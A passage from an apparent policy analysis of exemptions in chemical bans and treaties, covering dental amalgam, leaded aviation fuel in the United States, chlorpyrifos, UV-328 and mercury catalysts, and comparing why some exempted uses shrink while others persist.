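| Review | Twelfth conference | By the end of 2029 |
| End date | None | None |

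The words "strictly" and "medical" could make a large difference. Under the EU's test, being unable to afford resin does not give a patient a medical need for amalgam. The treaty's test leaves room to argue that such a patient does need amalgam, and the FDI World Dental Federation already describes the exception as protecting treatment where alternatives are "not yet available or viable". On that reading, dentists in a poorly funded health service could keep using amalgam for many patients.

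KZV Berlin, which represents dentists who treat publicly insured patients in the city, reads the EU's test narrowly. Its guidance, *BEMA Nr. 13 ab 01.01.2025*, limits amalgam to vulnerable patients who cannot cooperate enough for another kind of filling. Other patients cannot have amalgam, even if they ask for it and pay privately. Dentists should justify and carefully document every case, because courts have repeatedly demanded such records in disputes.

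Fear of liability may reduce use further than legislators intended. Britain already restricts amalgam for children and pregnant women, with an exception worded like the EU's. Bailey reports that many dentists find it safer to treat this rule as a complete ban because they are unsure how to justify an exception or whether their insurers would support them. The evidence is anecdotal, but if the report is accurate, some children who would benefit from amalgam do not get it.

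Low fees encourage dentists to use amalgam and the risk of complaints encourages them to avoid it, but neither has much to do with whether a patient needs it. A dentist who considers only the patient's needs also has no reason to take into account the filling's main hazard, the mercury released when the patient is eventually cremated.

Doctors also chose CFC inhalers patient by patient, but the parties to the Montreal Protocol capped the total tonnage. Amalgam will have no such cap, so the total will depend on what individual dentists decide. Governments may not know that total, because the parties to the Minamata Convention agreed that countries bound by the 2034 date, and without an exemption of their own, need not report under the phase-down rules. The secretariat still has to draft a new reporting form, and unless the form covers quantities, the parties may have little evidence to use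 when they review the exception.

### How much amalgam remains where governments have banned it

An EU ban on importing and manufacturing dental amalgam took effect in July 2026, with an exception for medical needs. Companies have until 31 May 2027 to report their first quantities under that exception. The EU's reports should eventually show how much amalgam the exception requires.

Figures from before the ban suggest that exempt use of amalgam will be small in some countries. In Germany, amalgam made up about 2.1 per cent of all fillings in 2023, according to Spitta, with marked differences between regions. The share was 1.76 per cent in Rhineland-Palatinate, where the state's dentists' body, KZV Rheinland-Pfalz (2024), expected the ban to change little. Even if German dentists judged amalgam necessary for every patient who received it in 2023, the exemption would cover only about one filling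 in fifty.

German dentists had been giving up amalgam for decades before the ban, so the exemption did not produce that low figure. Norway's phase-out also went fairly smoothly because amalgam use was already low. These cases show that few patients need amalgam where dentists have long practised with resin and someone pays for the extra time it takes. They are much weaker evidence about a country that bans amalgam while it is still the standard filling.

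The EU let member states delay its amalgam ban until 30 June 2026 if amalgam was the only filling that public insurance reimbursed at 90 per cent or more and the ban would disproportionately affect people on low incomes. States that delayed had to explain publicly how they would adapt by then. Germany did not use this option.

### The federations and the campaigners

The FDI World Dental Federation bases its case on access to treatment. In its statement to the *Sixth Conference of the Parties to the Minamata Convention* (2025), it pointed out that tooth decay affects 2.5 billion people and that many countries leave dental care out of universal health coverage. It argued that existing measures were already reducing amalgam use and that an early deadline would hurt the people least able to afford alternatives. It had warned in its earlier *COP4* statement that dentists would extract more teeth.

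Campaigners reply that dentists have used the substitutes successfully for years. In 2013 the World Alliance for Mercury-Free Dentistry cited the Nordic countries, Switzerland and Japan as examples (PR Newswire, *New UN treaty on mercury requires countries to phase down dental amalgam*). *Dental Amalgam Set to Be Phased out by 2034* (Shetty, 2025) reports that about 50 countries had phased out amalgam by 2025. They included Tanzania, Uganda and Gabon as well as the EU's members, which weakens the claim that only rich countries can manage without it.

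African governments also wanted the earlier date, although the federation argued that poorer countries needed more time. The governments said they lacked facilities to handle mercury waste safely, which made amalgam more dangerous for them than for countries with good waste systems. The campaigners have the better case on this point. But a ban on amalgam doesn't show what happens to patients afterwards. To test the federation's warning, researchers would have to count extractions and untreated decay as well as fillings.

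The federation's argument is strongest in Britain, where many patients depend on a public service that pays dentists poorly. The British Dental Association said a ban could be "the straw that breaks the back of NHS dentistry", according to Dental Tribune's *European Parliament votes to ban dental amalgam from 2025*. Bailey expects a ban to drive more dentists into private practice and lengthen waiting times, mainly for poorer patients. Better resins would help. So would higher fees and training in difficult cavities, both of which the government could provide well before 2034. If it does not, British dentists may find amalgam necessary for many patients, and the treaty would allow them to keep using it.

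## Leaded aviation fuel

Most small aircraft in the United States still burn leaded petrol, thirty years after the country banned it for cars. The ban did not cover aircraft, so pilots have never had to justify using leaded fuel, unlike dentists, who after 2034 will have to judge that a patient needs amalgam before using it. Congress wants leaded aviation fuel gone by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska. Until then, it bars most airports that sell the fuel from restricting it.

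### What the lead does

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air and ignites it with a spark. Higher compression gives more power for the same engine weight, which is important in an aircraft. But it also raises the temperature and pressure in the cylinder, and the fuel may then explode instead of burning smoothly. This is called knock, and it can destroy essential engine parts in flight. A fuel's octane number measures its resistance to knock, so high-compression engines need high-octane fuel.

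Refiners have added tetraethyl lead to aviation fuel since the 1920s to raise its octane number. Today's standard fuel, 100LL, has an octane number of 100 and would have about 94 without the lead, according to the National Academies' *Options for Reducing Lead Emissions from Piston-Engine Aircraft* (2021). The additive also lubricates the engine's valves. It may protect against knock better than the octane number indicates, since some engines need an unleaded fuel rated up to three points higher to run as safely.

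The "LL" in 100LL aviation fuel stands for "low lead". The fuel may contain up to 0.56 grams of lead per litre, which is low only compared with older grades that could contain 1.12. Lead deposits foul spark plugs, and the chemical that refiners add to clear the deposits produces a corrosive acid.

Ordinary car petrol cannot replace 100LL. Refineries ship the petrol with an octane number too low for most aircraft, and distributors then raise the number by adding ethanol, which corrodes aircraft parts.

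### A ban that never covered aircraft

EPA took lead out of American car petrol under section 211 of the Clean Air Act, which lets it regulate fuel for motor vehicles and for "nonroad" vehicles and engines. The Act does not count aircraft as nonroad vehicles, so, as the National Academies explain, EPA has no power under section 211 over fuel that only aircraft use. The rules it issued in the 1990s banned lead in car petrol from 1996 but did not cover aviation fuel.

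Aviation therefore has an exemption, and nobody had to show that it met anything like the Montreal Protocol's 1992 test. Piston aircraft carry patients, fight fires, spray crops and serve remote villages, but people also fly them for pleasure, using the same fuel supply. A regulator applying the test would have had to decide whether recreational flying was necessary for society and, if not, how to stop recreational pilots from buying the fuel.

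The test also requires users to take every economically feasible step to minimise use. In 2011 the standards body ASTM International defined a version of the fuel, 100VLL, with a maximum lead content about 20 per cent lower. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, accepted it for every aircraft that uses 100LL, but no refiner sells it. The National Academies suggest that refiners have no strong incentive to pay for the more expensive ingredients. Under the carve-out, nobody can require refiners to produce it.

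The Clean Air Act provides another way to regulate aircraft emissions. If EPA finds that they endanger public health, it must set emission standards for the engines, and the FAA must set standards for the fuel. According to the National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026), EPA made that finding for lead in October 2023, 27 years after the ban on leaded gasoline for cars. By July 2026 the FAA had still not proposed a fuel standard.

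### How much lead, and who is exposed

About 175,000 piston aircraft are actively flying in the United States, and they burned an estimated 180 million gallons of 100LL in 2023, according to the FAA's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026). That is about 681 million litres. Multiplying by the lead content gives the quantity of lead in the fuel:

| Assumed lead content | Grams per litre | Tonnes of lead a year |
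|---|---|---|
| Minimum the specification allows | 0.28 | 191 |
| Average of samples tested by an industry research council | 0.47 | 320 |
| Maximum the specification allows | 0.56 | 382 |

The middle figure is the most realistic and comes to about 1.8 kilograms per aircraft. Emissions are somewhat lower because some of the lead stays in the engine as deposits.

Aviation petrol makes up only about 0.1 per cent of the petrol that American refineries produce, but it is now the country's main source of lead emissions. Annual demand fell by nearly 60 per cent between 1981 and 2019, from 468 million to 197 million gallons, although no rule capped it.

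Lead damages children's developing brains, and scientists have found no safe level of exposure. Santa Clara County in California commissioned a study of blood lead in children living around Reid-Hillview, an airport in San Jose. The researchers, from the Mountain Data Group, accounted for other sources of lead, the children's characteristics and differences between neighbourhoods. They found that blood lead was higher near the airport and downwind of it, and rose with exposure to piston-engine traffic, according to a summary in *Comments on the Draft Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that campaigns for a faster phase-out.

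Other studies also link living near airports to higher blood lead. In 2011 Miranda and colleagues found that blood lead was 4.4 per cent higher in children living within 500 metres of an airport than in other children, and 2.1 per cent higher within 1,500 metres. In Michigan, Zahran and colleagues found that blood lead near airports fell in the months after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when fewer aircraft flew. Old paint and pipes, the usual alternative explanations, did not change in those months, so the fall is stronger evidence than distance alone that aircraft raise blood lead.

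The effect on each child seems to be small. EPA concluded in 2020 that lead in the air at and near airports was typically well below the national limit, though it exceeded the limit at some airports, close to where pilots test their engines before take-off. But the effects add up across many children. One group of researchers estimated that each year of emissions costs Americans $1.06 billion in lifetime earnings through lower IQ.

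### One fuel and one tank

Only a minority of aircraft need 100-octane fuel, but estimates of how many differ. In 2011 the FAA examined the certificates of the registered fleet and concluded that 43 per cent of aircraft required it. That figure is probably too high, as many manufacturers since the early 1970s have certified aircraft only for 100LL simply because airports sold nothing else. Swift Fuels, which makes a 94-octane unleaded fuel called UL94, estimated that about 68 per cent of the fleet could use UL94, leaving about 32 per cent that could not.

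The aircraft with the most powerful engines also fly the most. The National Academies estimate that roughly a quarter of the fleet burns more than half of the fuel. They also estimate that switching every low-performance aircraft to unleaded UL94 would cut lead emissions by up to 30 per cent, even though most of the fleet would no longer use leaded fuel.

Airports once stocked several grades of aviation petrol. During the 1960s airlines and armed forces switched to jet engines, and the remaining demand was too small to support producing, transporting and storing each grade separately. By 1972 the industry had settled on 100LL because every piston aircraft could use it. No regulator ordered the change. Using one grade saved money, but owners of aircraft with less demanding engines had to buy fuel made for the most demanding ones.

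A second tank and pump for unleaded fuel would cost an airport more than $100,000, which thousands of small airports probably cannot afford. About 3,200 American airports sell 100LL, and the FAA counts 212 that sell unleaded fuel. Most of these probably sell ethanol-free car petrol, which suits some low-powered engines. In early 2025, 172 airports sold it and only 36 sold UL94, according to the 2026 primer from the National Academies. At airports that sold both UL94 and 100LL in July 2024, UL94 cost an average of $0.68 a gallon more than 100LL.

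Swift has sold 5.8 million gallons of unleaded fuel since 2015, according to Inside Climate News' *The Clock Is Ticking on Leaded Aviation Fuel*. That is about 3 per cent of what American aircraft burn in a year. Few airports sell the fuel, so owners have little reason to seek approval to use it, which leaves airports with few potential customers and little reason to stock it.

New aircraft will not solve the problem soon. Fewer than 1,000 piston aircraft join the fleet each year, so replacing all 175,000 at that rate would take at least 175 years. The average single-engine aircraft in use is about 50 years old.

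### The search for a substitute

The FAA stepped up its tests of unleaded fuels in the mid-1990s, because it worried that regulators might restrict leaded aviation fuel next. Researchers screened more than 250 combinations of fuels and additives and tried nearly 50 of the best in full-size engines. None met all the requirements. The National Academies describe what went wrong with each family of additives:

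- Aromatics, such as toluene, can burn badly and leave soot.
- Oxygenates, such as ethanol, reduce an aircraft's range, and some may contaminate groundwater.
- Aromatic amines raise octane well but attack rubber, sealants and some paints.
- Manganese compounds come closest to lead but may be toxic and leave deposits in the engine.

In 2012 the FAA set up a committee of manufacturers, fuel producers, aviation associations and officials. It recommended that the FAA test candidate fuels centrally, so that developers would not each have to repeat the work. The resulting programme, the Piston Aviation Fuels Initiative (PAFI), received 17 proposals from six developers and chose two for full testing, one from Shell and one from Swift. The FAA suspended the tests in June 2018, with about a third of the aircraft work done, but could not publish the specific reasons because of confidentiality agreements.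 Swift left the programme, and Shell's improved fuel failed its engine tests in 2019.

In 2021 the National Academies wrote that tens of thousands of aircraft could not fly safely without leaded fuel. In 2022 the FAA approved an unleaded fuel, G100UL, for almost every piston aeroplane. General Aviation Modifications, Inc. (GAMI) developed the fuel and obtained approval through the FAA's traditional certification process instead of PAFI.

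### The three fuels of 2026

Three companies or partnerships now offer 100-octane unleaded fuels. The table shows where each stood in the summer of 2026, based on the FAA's plan and *FAA refines unleaded fuel transition framework* by AOPA, the main association of American aircraft owners and pilots.

| Fuel | Developer | Approval | ASTM specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| G100UL | GAMI | Nearly all piston aeroplanes; helicopters pending | Applying; uses its own for now |
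| 100R | Swift Fuels | More than 1,200 engine models and 1,600 aircraft models; fleet authorisation expected in 2027 | Production specification |
| UL100E | LyondellBasell and VP Racing | None yet; fleet authorisation expected in 2027 | Test specification only |

A developer can seek approval for a new fuel in two ways. Under the traditional route, it tests the fuel, keeps the data and sells each aircraft owner a supplemental type certificate, which is permission to modify the aircraft. The FAA checks that the engine and aircraft meet its safety rules with the new fuel. It does not require the fuel to perform as well as 100LL, or check whether the fuel suits the tanks, lorries and hoses that deliver it.

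Congress created the other route, fleet authorisation, in 2018. The FAA leads the testing, which includes delivery equipment, and owners do not have to buy a certificate. The fuel must also have an ASTM specification, which producers, distributors and aircraft manufacturers agree on. Many large refiners want evidence that the industry accepts a fuel before they invest in making it, so G100UL's early approval did not bring it a large market. GAMI has made more than a million gallons of G100UL, but only four airports sell it.

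Pilots can mix any of the three new unleaded fuels with 100LL in the tank, but AVweb's *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here* reports that no developer supports mixing its fuel with a rival's. GAMI had earlier said that G100UL could be mixed with Swift's fuels in approved aircraft, but Swift advised against it. The FAA is testing 50-50 blends to find out whether the new fuels are compatible. If they are not, and different regions choose different ones, a pilot on a long flight might land at an airport that sells only a fuel that can't be mixed with what is already in the tank.

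The FAA expects the market to settle on one fuel. AOPA doubts that it can, because the industry cannot support three, and wants the FAA to help choose.

Approved fuels have also had problems in service. In 2024 the aircraft maker Cirrus warned that G100UL could degrade the sealant in its fuel tanks. A Californian mechanic reported that the fuel damaged paint and made rubber seals swell beyond their limits after five or six days of soaking. GAMI recommends replacing those seals with ones made from other materials. It also investigated leaks reported in 11 of the about 150 aircraft using G100UL in California. All but one had blue stains from the dye in 100LL, which showed that they had leaked before. This weakens the case against G100UL but does not rule out that it made old leaks worse.

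In 2023 the University of North Dakota reported unusual wear around the engine valves of aircraft that used UL94. Lycoming, the engine maker, later said the fuel might contribute under certain conditions, but it could not establish a single cause. The fuel's role is plausible because lead lubricates those parts.

These reports make airports nervous about liability. According to the FAA, most fuel sellers' insurance covers the cost of the fuel but not accidents the fuel causes. A small airport that switches early therefore takes on a risk it would avoid by continuing to sell 100LL.

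### Whether an alternative already exists

Aircraft owners have long hoped for a "drop-in" fuel that they could use without paperwork or modifications. The FAA decided in its July 2026 plan that this is not feasible. One reason is that a drop-in fuel would have to meet the specification for 100LL, which requires at least 0.28 grams of lead per litre, so no unleaded fuel could qualify. A more substantial reason is that years of PAFI testing produced no unleaded fuel that met the requirements of every engine and the rest of the specification.

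Every aircraft will need at least a new label by the fuel cap, a supplement to its flight manual and an entry in its logbook. Some may need new pistons, a system that injects fluid to prevent knock, or even a new engine. The FAA does not yet know how many aircraft will need these larger changes, so it cannot estimate the total cost.

In March 2026, Earthjustice and several community groups argued in comments on an earlier draft that approved alternatives already existed for nearly all piston aircraft. They are right about approvals because of G100UL, but that fuel is not yet approved for helicopters, and only four of the country's airports sell it.

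Under the 1992 test, an alternative can be feasible even if owners have to change a label or a seal, so it would not have to be a drop-in fuel. G100UL might well pass on technical grounds for many aeroplanes but still fail on availability, which depends partly on government action. The FAA acknowledges that without a mandate, owners may lack the motivation to convert and airports to supply the fuel.

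Earthjustice therefore wants the FAA to finish a rule against leaded fuel by the end of 2028, so that producers and airports can plan for 2030. The FAA accepts that it will need regulations to end the use of 100LL, but it intends to start writing them only after comparing the fuels and seeing some of them in wider use. Waiting reduces the risk that owners will have to pay for modifications to suit a fuel that later fails, but it also leaves refiners without a firm date while they decide whether to invest.

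### The duty to keep leaded fuel on sale

The Montreal Protocol merely permitted production for essential uses, whereas American law protects the sale of leaded aviation fuel. Section 770 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 bars airports that accept federal grants from restricting or prohibiting the sale of 100LL, a leaded fuel, if it was available there at any time in 2022. Violations carry a penalty of up to $5,000 a day.

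The restriction ends on 31 December 2030, or earlier if the airport or a fuel seller there offers a qualifying unleaded replacement. To qualify, the fuel must be authorised by the FAA for nearly all piston aircraft and engine models and meet an industry consensus standard or another standard the FAA considers appropriate. If GAMI obtains the ASTM specification it is now seeking, airports that sell G100UL could have a good argument for dropping 100LL before 2030.

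Earthjustice reads the law more narrowly than the FAA does. It argues that an airport may not prohibit others from selling leaded fuel but may stop selling it itself, for example by filling its only tank with unleaded. The first version of the bill required that leaded fuel remain available for purchase, but Congress dropped that requirement. Earthjustice's reading is reasonable given the law's wording, but the FAA (2026) says it is enforcing grant obligations so that airports "continue to offer leaded 100LL" until safe replacements are widely accessible.

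Santa Clara County stopped selling 100LL at Reid-Hillview and its other airport in January 2022, citing the blood-lead study. In March 2025 the FAA ruled that the county had broken its grant obligations and told it to allow access to the fuel. The county appealed, and in August 2026 neither airport was selling 100LL. A California judge, meanwhile, refused in June 2025 to order sales of unleaded fuel, citing the lack of industry consensus and of an ASTM specification, according to a headline from EAGLE, the joint government-industry programme that coordinates the phase-out.

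Congress had a safety reason for section 770. A pilot whose engine needs 100 octane could land at an airport that sells only UL94 and be unable to refuel, or fill up with the wrong fuel and risk knock in flight. But the law also protects 100LL's position at most airports, because they have a single tank and could sell an unleaded fuel only by replacing 100LL.

### 2030, 2032 and the last supplier

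The 2024 Act directs the FAA to help eliminate leaded fuel by the end of 2030 without harming the safe and efficient operation of the fleet. It calls for a plan to do this "to the extent practicable". The FAA has called 2030 a national deadline, but at an air show in July 2026 its deputy administrator described it as "aggressive" and said the agency would not put meeting it ahead of safety. Jack Pelton, head of the Experimental Aircraft Association, called the deadline "a real stretch".

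The FAA's schedule leaves little time to replace 100LL by the end of 2030. The agency expects to finish approving and comparing the fuels in spring 2027, then to let the market gain experience until mid-to-late 2028. An FAA specialist estimates that a distribution network takes 18 to 24 months to build, and refiners may need more than two years to start large-scale production. If refiners wait for approval in spring 2027, the new fuel may not be plentiful until the second half of 2029. Outside Alaska, the supply system holds 9 to 18 months' worth of 100LL. For that stock to be used up by the end of 2030, refiners would have to start cutting production between mid-2029 and early 2030, just as the replacement was arriving.

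Airports with only one tank cannot phase in the new fuel, so they have to use up the old fuel and then switch. Local owners must have modified their aircraft by then. California has separately banned the sale of leaded aviation fuel from 1 January 2031.

Congress has barred the FAA and EPA from restricting 100LL in Alaska until 31 December 2032, or until six months after the FAA finds that an approved unleaded fuel is widely available there, whichever comes first. Alaska has until then because many of its communities have no transport other than aircraft. Fuel usually arrives in bulk once a year, in summer, and many remote places keep it in a single large tank that they cannot safely empty. The FAA may allow them to mix leaded and unleaded fuel in that tank during the transition.

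The phase-out could also come early, because only one company, Innospec, supplies tetraethyl lead to the American market. Innospec has said it will make the additive until at least 2030, but it wants to stop. The FAA warns that the only other potential sources include China. DDT users likewise depend on a single factory.

The supply of leaded fuel is most at risk in Alaska's last two years. At the average lead content, the whole country's fuel requires about 500 tonnes of tetraethyl lead a year, but Alaska's share, about 8.5 million gallons, would need only 24 tonnes. Unless buyers elsewhere still wanted the additive, Innospec would have to keep a hazardous plant running for less than 5 per cent of its present American sales, or someone would have to stockpile enough. Section 770 forbids airports to restrict leaded fuel but does not require Innospec to make the additive.

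## Why some exempted uses shrink and others last

The exemption for CFC inhalers lasted twenty years, but leaded aviation fuel is still on sale thirty years after the United States banned leaded petrol for cars. The table compares these two uses with the other five. The baselines come from different years, so the shares are better for judging whether a use has shrunk than for ranking the cases.

| Use | Who decides | Test | Cap | End date | In force | Share of earlier quantity left | What reduced it |
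|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC inhalers | Treaty parties, yearly | Essential, no feasible alternative | Tonnage | Each grant expired | 1996–2015 | 1.8% of late-1990s use permitted in 2015, then zero | New propellants; end dates for each drug |
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | Treaty parties, yearly | Market disruption, no feasible alternative | Tonnage | Each grant expired | 2005–2025 | 0.02% of the 2005 allowance in 2025, then zero | Other fumigants and methods; shrinking grants |
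| Methyl bromide, quarantine and pre-shipment | Each government | Official pest rules | None | None | Since 2005 | About 80% of the level a few years earlier | Phosphine; New Zealand's air limits |
| Halon 1301 in aircraft | Nobody, for old stock | None, for old stock | None, but stock is finite | None worldwide | Since 1994 | Use unknown; 49% of 2015's available stock left in 2022 | Little so far |
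| DDT for malaria | Each government | No safe, effective, affordable local alternative | None | None | Since 2004 | 6% of the 2008 peak in 2023 | Bed nets, newer insecticides, resistance, less spraying |
| Dental amalgam | Each dentist | Necessary for the patient | None | None | EU since 2025; treaty from 2034 | No data yet | Before the bans, dentists' growing use of resin |
| Leaded aviation fuel | Nobody; the ban never covered it | None | None | 2030 target, 2032 in Alaska | Since 1996 | 38% of 1981 use in 2023 | Lower demand, not a rule |

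Four factors might explain why some exempted uses shrank and others lasted: whether users had a substitute, how regulators designed the exemption, who had the power to insist on it, and whether the product stayed available and effective.

### Missing substitutes

The simplest explanation is that an exempted use lasts until something can replace the product. This fits CFC inhalers, because the permitted amounts fell as regulators approved CFC-free versions of one drug after another. It also fits halon in cargo compartments, where no aircraft manufacturer has approved a replacement. Until 2022, it also fit aircraft that need 100-octane fuel.

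Other exempted uses have lasted even though substitutes exist. Exporters have effective alternatives for nearly all of the 3,000 tonnes of methyl bromide they use each year before shipment. Perhaps two-thirds of American piston aircraft could burn an unleaded fuel that few airports sell. Russia's inhaler manufacturers had CFC-free formulas but could not afford the equipment. Southern African health ministries keep using DDT largely because the newer insecticides cost more.

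The 1992 test requires an alternative to be economically feasible and available, so a substitute was arguably missing in all these cases. Defined this broadly, a missing substitute can mean almost any obstacle, which does not help a government decide whether to pay for laboratory research or for a second fuel tank.

### Chlorpyrifos: from seven exemptions to 22

In 2025 the parties to the Stockholm Convention granted many exemptions that their own experts had not recommended. Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide that damages the nervous system, and researchers have linked exposure before birth to impaired brain development. At least 44 countries have banned it, according to Pesticide Action & Agroecology Network's *PAN International at Stockholm* (2025).

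The Stockholm Convention's expert committee recommended a worldwide ban on chlorpyrifos with seven exemptions: pests of rice, citrus, peanuts and sugar cane, locusts, cattle ticks, and insects that attack wooden foundations. The parties approved 22, according to Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention*.

The increase was larger than those numbers suggest. The official text, in Tractatenblad's *Verdrag van Stockholm inzake persistente organische verontreinigende stoffen* (2026), from the Dutch treaty series, counts each crop as one exemption however many pests it covers. Soya beans have ten pests on the list and maize has eight. Altogether the parties exempted 58 combinations of crop and pest, whereas the committee had recommended six. (The crop-by-crop format was not new. The parties had used it for another insecticide,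 endosulfan, in a decision that the Government of Canada reprints.)

Governments made the extra requests during the conference, so the committee never reviewed them. Russia requested an exemption for use on rapeseed, and Costa Rica for use on pineapple. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, some delegates objected that adding requests this way undermined the listing process, but many cited food security and a lack of alternatives that had proved effective in their own countries.

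India's pesticide manufacturers, who campaigned against the ban, argue for exemptions in AgriBusiness Global's *India*. They say that spraying a hectare once with chlorpyrifos costs $2.40 to $12, while most registered alternatives cost $7 to $72. Many newer products need repeat sprays, and some pests are becoming resistant to them. The manufacturers also say that India has registered no alternative for cutworms in chickpeas, root grubs in onions or termites in wheat.

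The cost difference is a serious argument for poor farmers, although the two price ranges overlap. The lack of registered alternatives is a weaker argument, because the Indian government decides which products to register and could encourage applications for others. The manufacturers call chlorpyrifos one of the best options against resistant moths on cabbage, so farmers evidently have other options for that crop. Campaigners say that alternatives exist for pineapple and maize too.

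The committee could have examined these claims crop by crop. Some of the 15 added uses may lack a substitute, but the parties exempted them without checking. The ban took effect on 9 October 2026, and the exemptions last five years from that date, according to COLEAD's *Chlorpyrifos addition to the Stockholm Convention*.

### UV-328: the chemical in 4,000 aircraft

UV-328 protects plastics and paints from sunlight. While the expert committee was reviewing it, the airline industry said, incorrectly, that it was already moving to alternatives for sealing tapes and adhesives. After the parties agreed to the ban in 2023, it emerged that the tapes and adhesives still contained UV-328. This affected nearly 4,000 aircraft destined for more than 60 countries. Each aircraft contained 8 or 9 grams, for a total of 32 to 36 kilograms across all of them.

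The ban on UV-328 entered into force on 26 February 2025, according to the Stockholm Convention. Ten weeks later, the parties added an exemption for aircraft, which Ethiopia had proposed. IPEN, an international network of environmental groups, and its Alaskan member group ACAT (2025) had warned that reopening the decision would set a dangerous precedent. The exemption, set out in the United Nations' *Amendment to Annex A on the listing of UV-328* (2025), covers coatings as well as tapes and adhesives. IPEN objected that negotiators had added coatings in a closed session, and that including them could raise use of UV-328 to 200 times what the industry had originally requested.

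The exemption covers use but not production, and it expires by the end of 2030. The industry had expected to use alternatives, but it did not know what its suppliers had put into the aircraft, so its problem was not simply a missing substitute. Users may therefore need an exemption from a ban because they discover too late that they depend on the product.

### Mercury: agreeing that a substitute works

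Some factories use a mercury catalyst to make vinyl chloride, the raw material for PVC plastic. The Minamata Convention allows this until five years after its parties establish that mercury-free production is technically and economically feasible. The EU, Norway and the United States proposed making that finding in November 2025, and the African Group, Britain, Thailand and several others supported it.

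China said that feasibility was still highly uncertain and, with India's support, asked for further discussion. One party refused to accept the evidence and wanted a report on how to judge feasibility. Others thought such a report would set a dangerous precedent. The parties postponed the question to their next conference, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

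In 2023 the parties agreed on mercury-free production of another group of chemicals, the methylates and ethylates of sodium and potassium. So the procedure can work, but it puts the burden of proof on those who want the use to end. For vinyl chloride, mercury-free production does not count as an alternative until every government accepts it. Under the 1992 test, by contrast, a government has to show that it has no feasible alternative.

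At the same meeting, Bangladesh, India and Thailand asked for five-year extensions for certain products that contain mercury. Several delegates doubted that the requests met the treaty's requirements, but the parties granted all three.

### The form of the exemption

Both uses that the parties capped and reviewed every year have fallen to zero, and none of the five uncapped uses has. The two exemptions for methyl bromide differ in the same way, even though the chemical is the same. This is good evidence that caps and reviews help, but DDT use fell by 94 per cent without a cap, and Canada's methyl bromide allowance stayed the same for six years despite yearly reviews. Governments may also accept a shrinking cap more readily when they already expect a substitute, in which case the cap is partly a sign that a substitute is likely.

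End dates seem to help even without a cap. Once no state was registered to use the fluorochemical PFOS in carpets, clothing, packaging and several other products, the parties permanently closed those exemptions, according to a treaty text published by the UK government (2024). They applied the same rule to more chemicals in 2025, according to ECOLEX's *Exemptions* (2025).

The first extension under the Stockholm Convention came only in 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the Triple Conference of the Parties* (2025). It gave South Korea four more years to use existing stocks of PFOS and PFOA in firefighting foam. Under the Minamata Convention, all exemptions from the 2020 deadlines expired at the end of 2025 except the three that had been extended, and no government can request them again.

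When an exemption has an expiry date, the user has to request an extension to keep it. South Korea had to ask all the other parties for more time, whereas Zimbabwe, with no such deadline, can keep spraying DDT until the parties decide otherwise. However, lapsed exemptions are weaker evidence than they seem that expiry dates end uses, because companies may have already given up some of those uses.

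Several of the newest exemptions will last much longer. In 2025 the parties also banned medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, which make plastics flexible and help lubricate metal during cutting. They allowed metalworking fluids until 2036 and many spare parts until 2041, according to Tractatenblad. Coatings for repairing military and space equipment are allowed until the equipment goes out of service, subject to a review by 2041. IPEN says that every use of these chemicals has a safer alternative. That may be true of new products, but redesigning a part for a vehicle that is no longer made could cost more than the part is worth. Such a use should shrink slowly as the old equipment wears out.

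### Bargaining power

Governments have often obtained longer or larger exemptions than the evidence seemed to justify. One party moved the end date for dental amalgam from 2030 to 2034. The United States received 60 per cent of the first critical-use allowance for methyl bromide while its companies held more than a year's supply.

At the end of the 2025 Stockholm conference, the EU asked governments to stop requesting exemptions that experts had not reviewed. An observer recalled that the EU itself had requested exemptions for military uses of chlorinated paraffins, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The Council of the European Union noted that the EU needed the exemption for UV-328.

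Smaller countries can also win exemptions. Ethiopia proposed the one for UV-328, and Bangladesh won its extension on the same terms as India. Parties to the Stockholm and Minamata conventions normally decide by consensus, and the Minamata parties have never agreed on a rule for voting on matters of substance, so a determined government can hold up a decision. About 20 countries, including India, have a further advantage under the Stockholm Convention because a new ban binds them only if they ratify it, Down To Earth reports.

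Bargaining power explains how exemptions begin better than it explains how they end. The United States started with a large share of the critical uses of methyl bromide but had none left by 2017. India was long the biggest user of DDT, and its government came to support the phase-out. Both countries could presumably have resisted the phase-outs longer, but they had less reason to once their users had alternatives. Leaded aviation fuel is harder to classify. Congress protected its sale in 2024, 28 years after the ban on leaded fuel for cars, but it had a safety reason to do so.

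### Lost suppliers and lost effectiveness

A use can also end because the product stops working. Insect resistance explains part of the decline in DDT use but none of the other cases.

Losing a supplier could also shrink an exempted use, but this has mostly not happened yet. DDT and the lead additive for American aviation fuel each depend on a single supplier. Aircraft may run short of halon around 2035, about five years before their permission to use it ends. Rules described in a paper for ICAO allow recycled halon in the cargo compartments and engines of existing aircraft until 2040.

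None of the seven uses has yet ended because a supplier left. Poor supplies helped to interrupt Botswana's DDT spraying, but only temporarily. But the risk of a supplier leaving grows as an exempted use shrinks, because fewer customers remain to cover the cost of its plant.

### Whether there would be a ban without exemptions

IPEN (2025) argued before the Stockholm conference that a complete ban is the most effective way to protect people and the environment from the chemicals under discussion. Defenders of exemptions usually argue that governments would otherwise have rejected or delayed the ban.

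The Rotterdam Convention, whose parties met during the same two weeks in 2025, offers a rough test of this defence. It requires countries to share information about the hazardous chemicals they trade but does not ban them, so its parties have no exemptions to offer. A few days after the Stockholm parties agreed to eliminate chlorpyrifos, the Rotterdam parties could not agree even to share information about it. Russia, which had obtained its rapeseed exemption under the Stockholm Convention, opposed the Rotterdam listing. The parties also failed to agree on seven other chemicals.

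The comparison is imperfect because some governments fear that a Rotterdam listing leads private certification schemes to reject their farmers' crops, and an exemption would not remove that fear. Still, Russia accepted a ban that exempted its rapeseed growers, then blocked a much weaker measure that could not exempt them. This suggests that exemptions help win consent.

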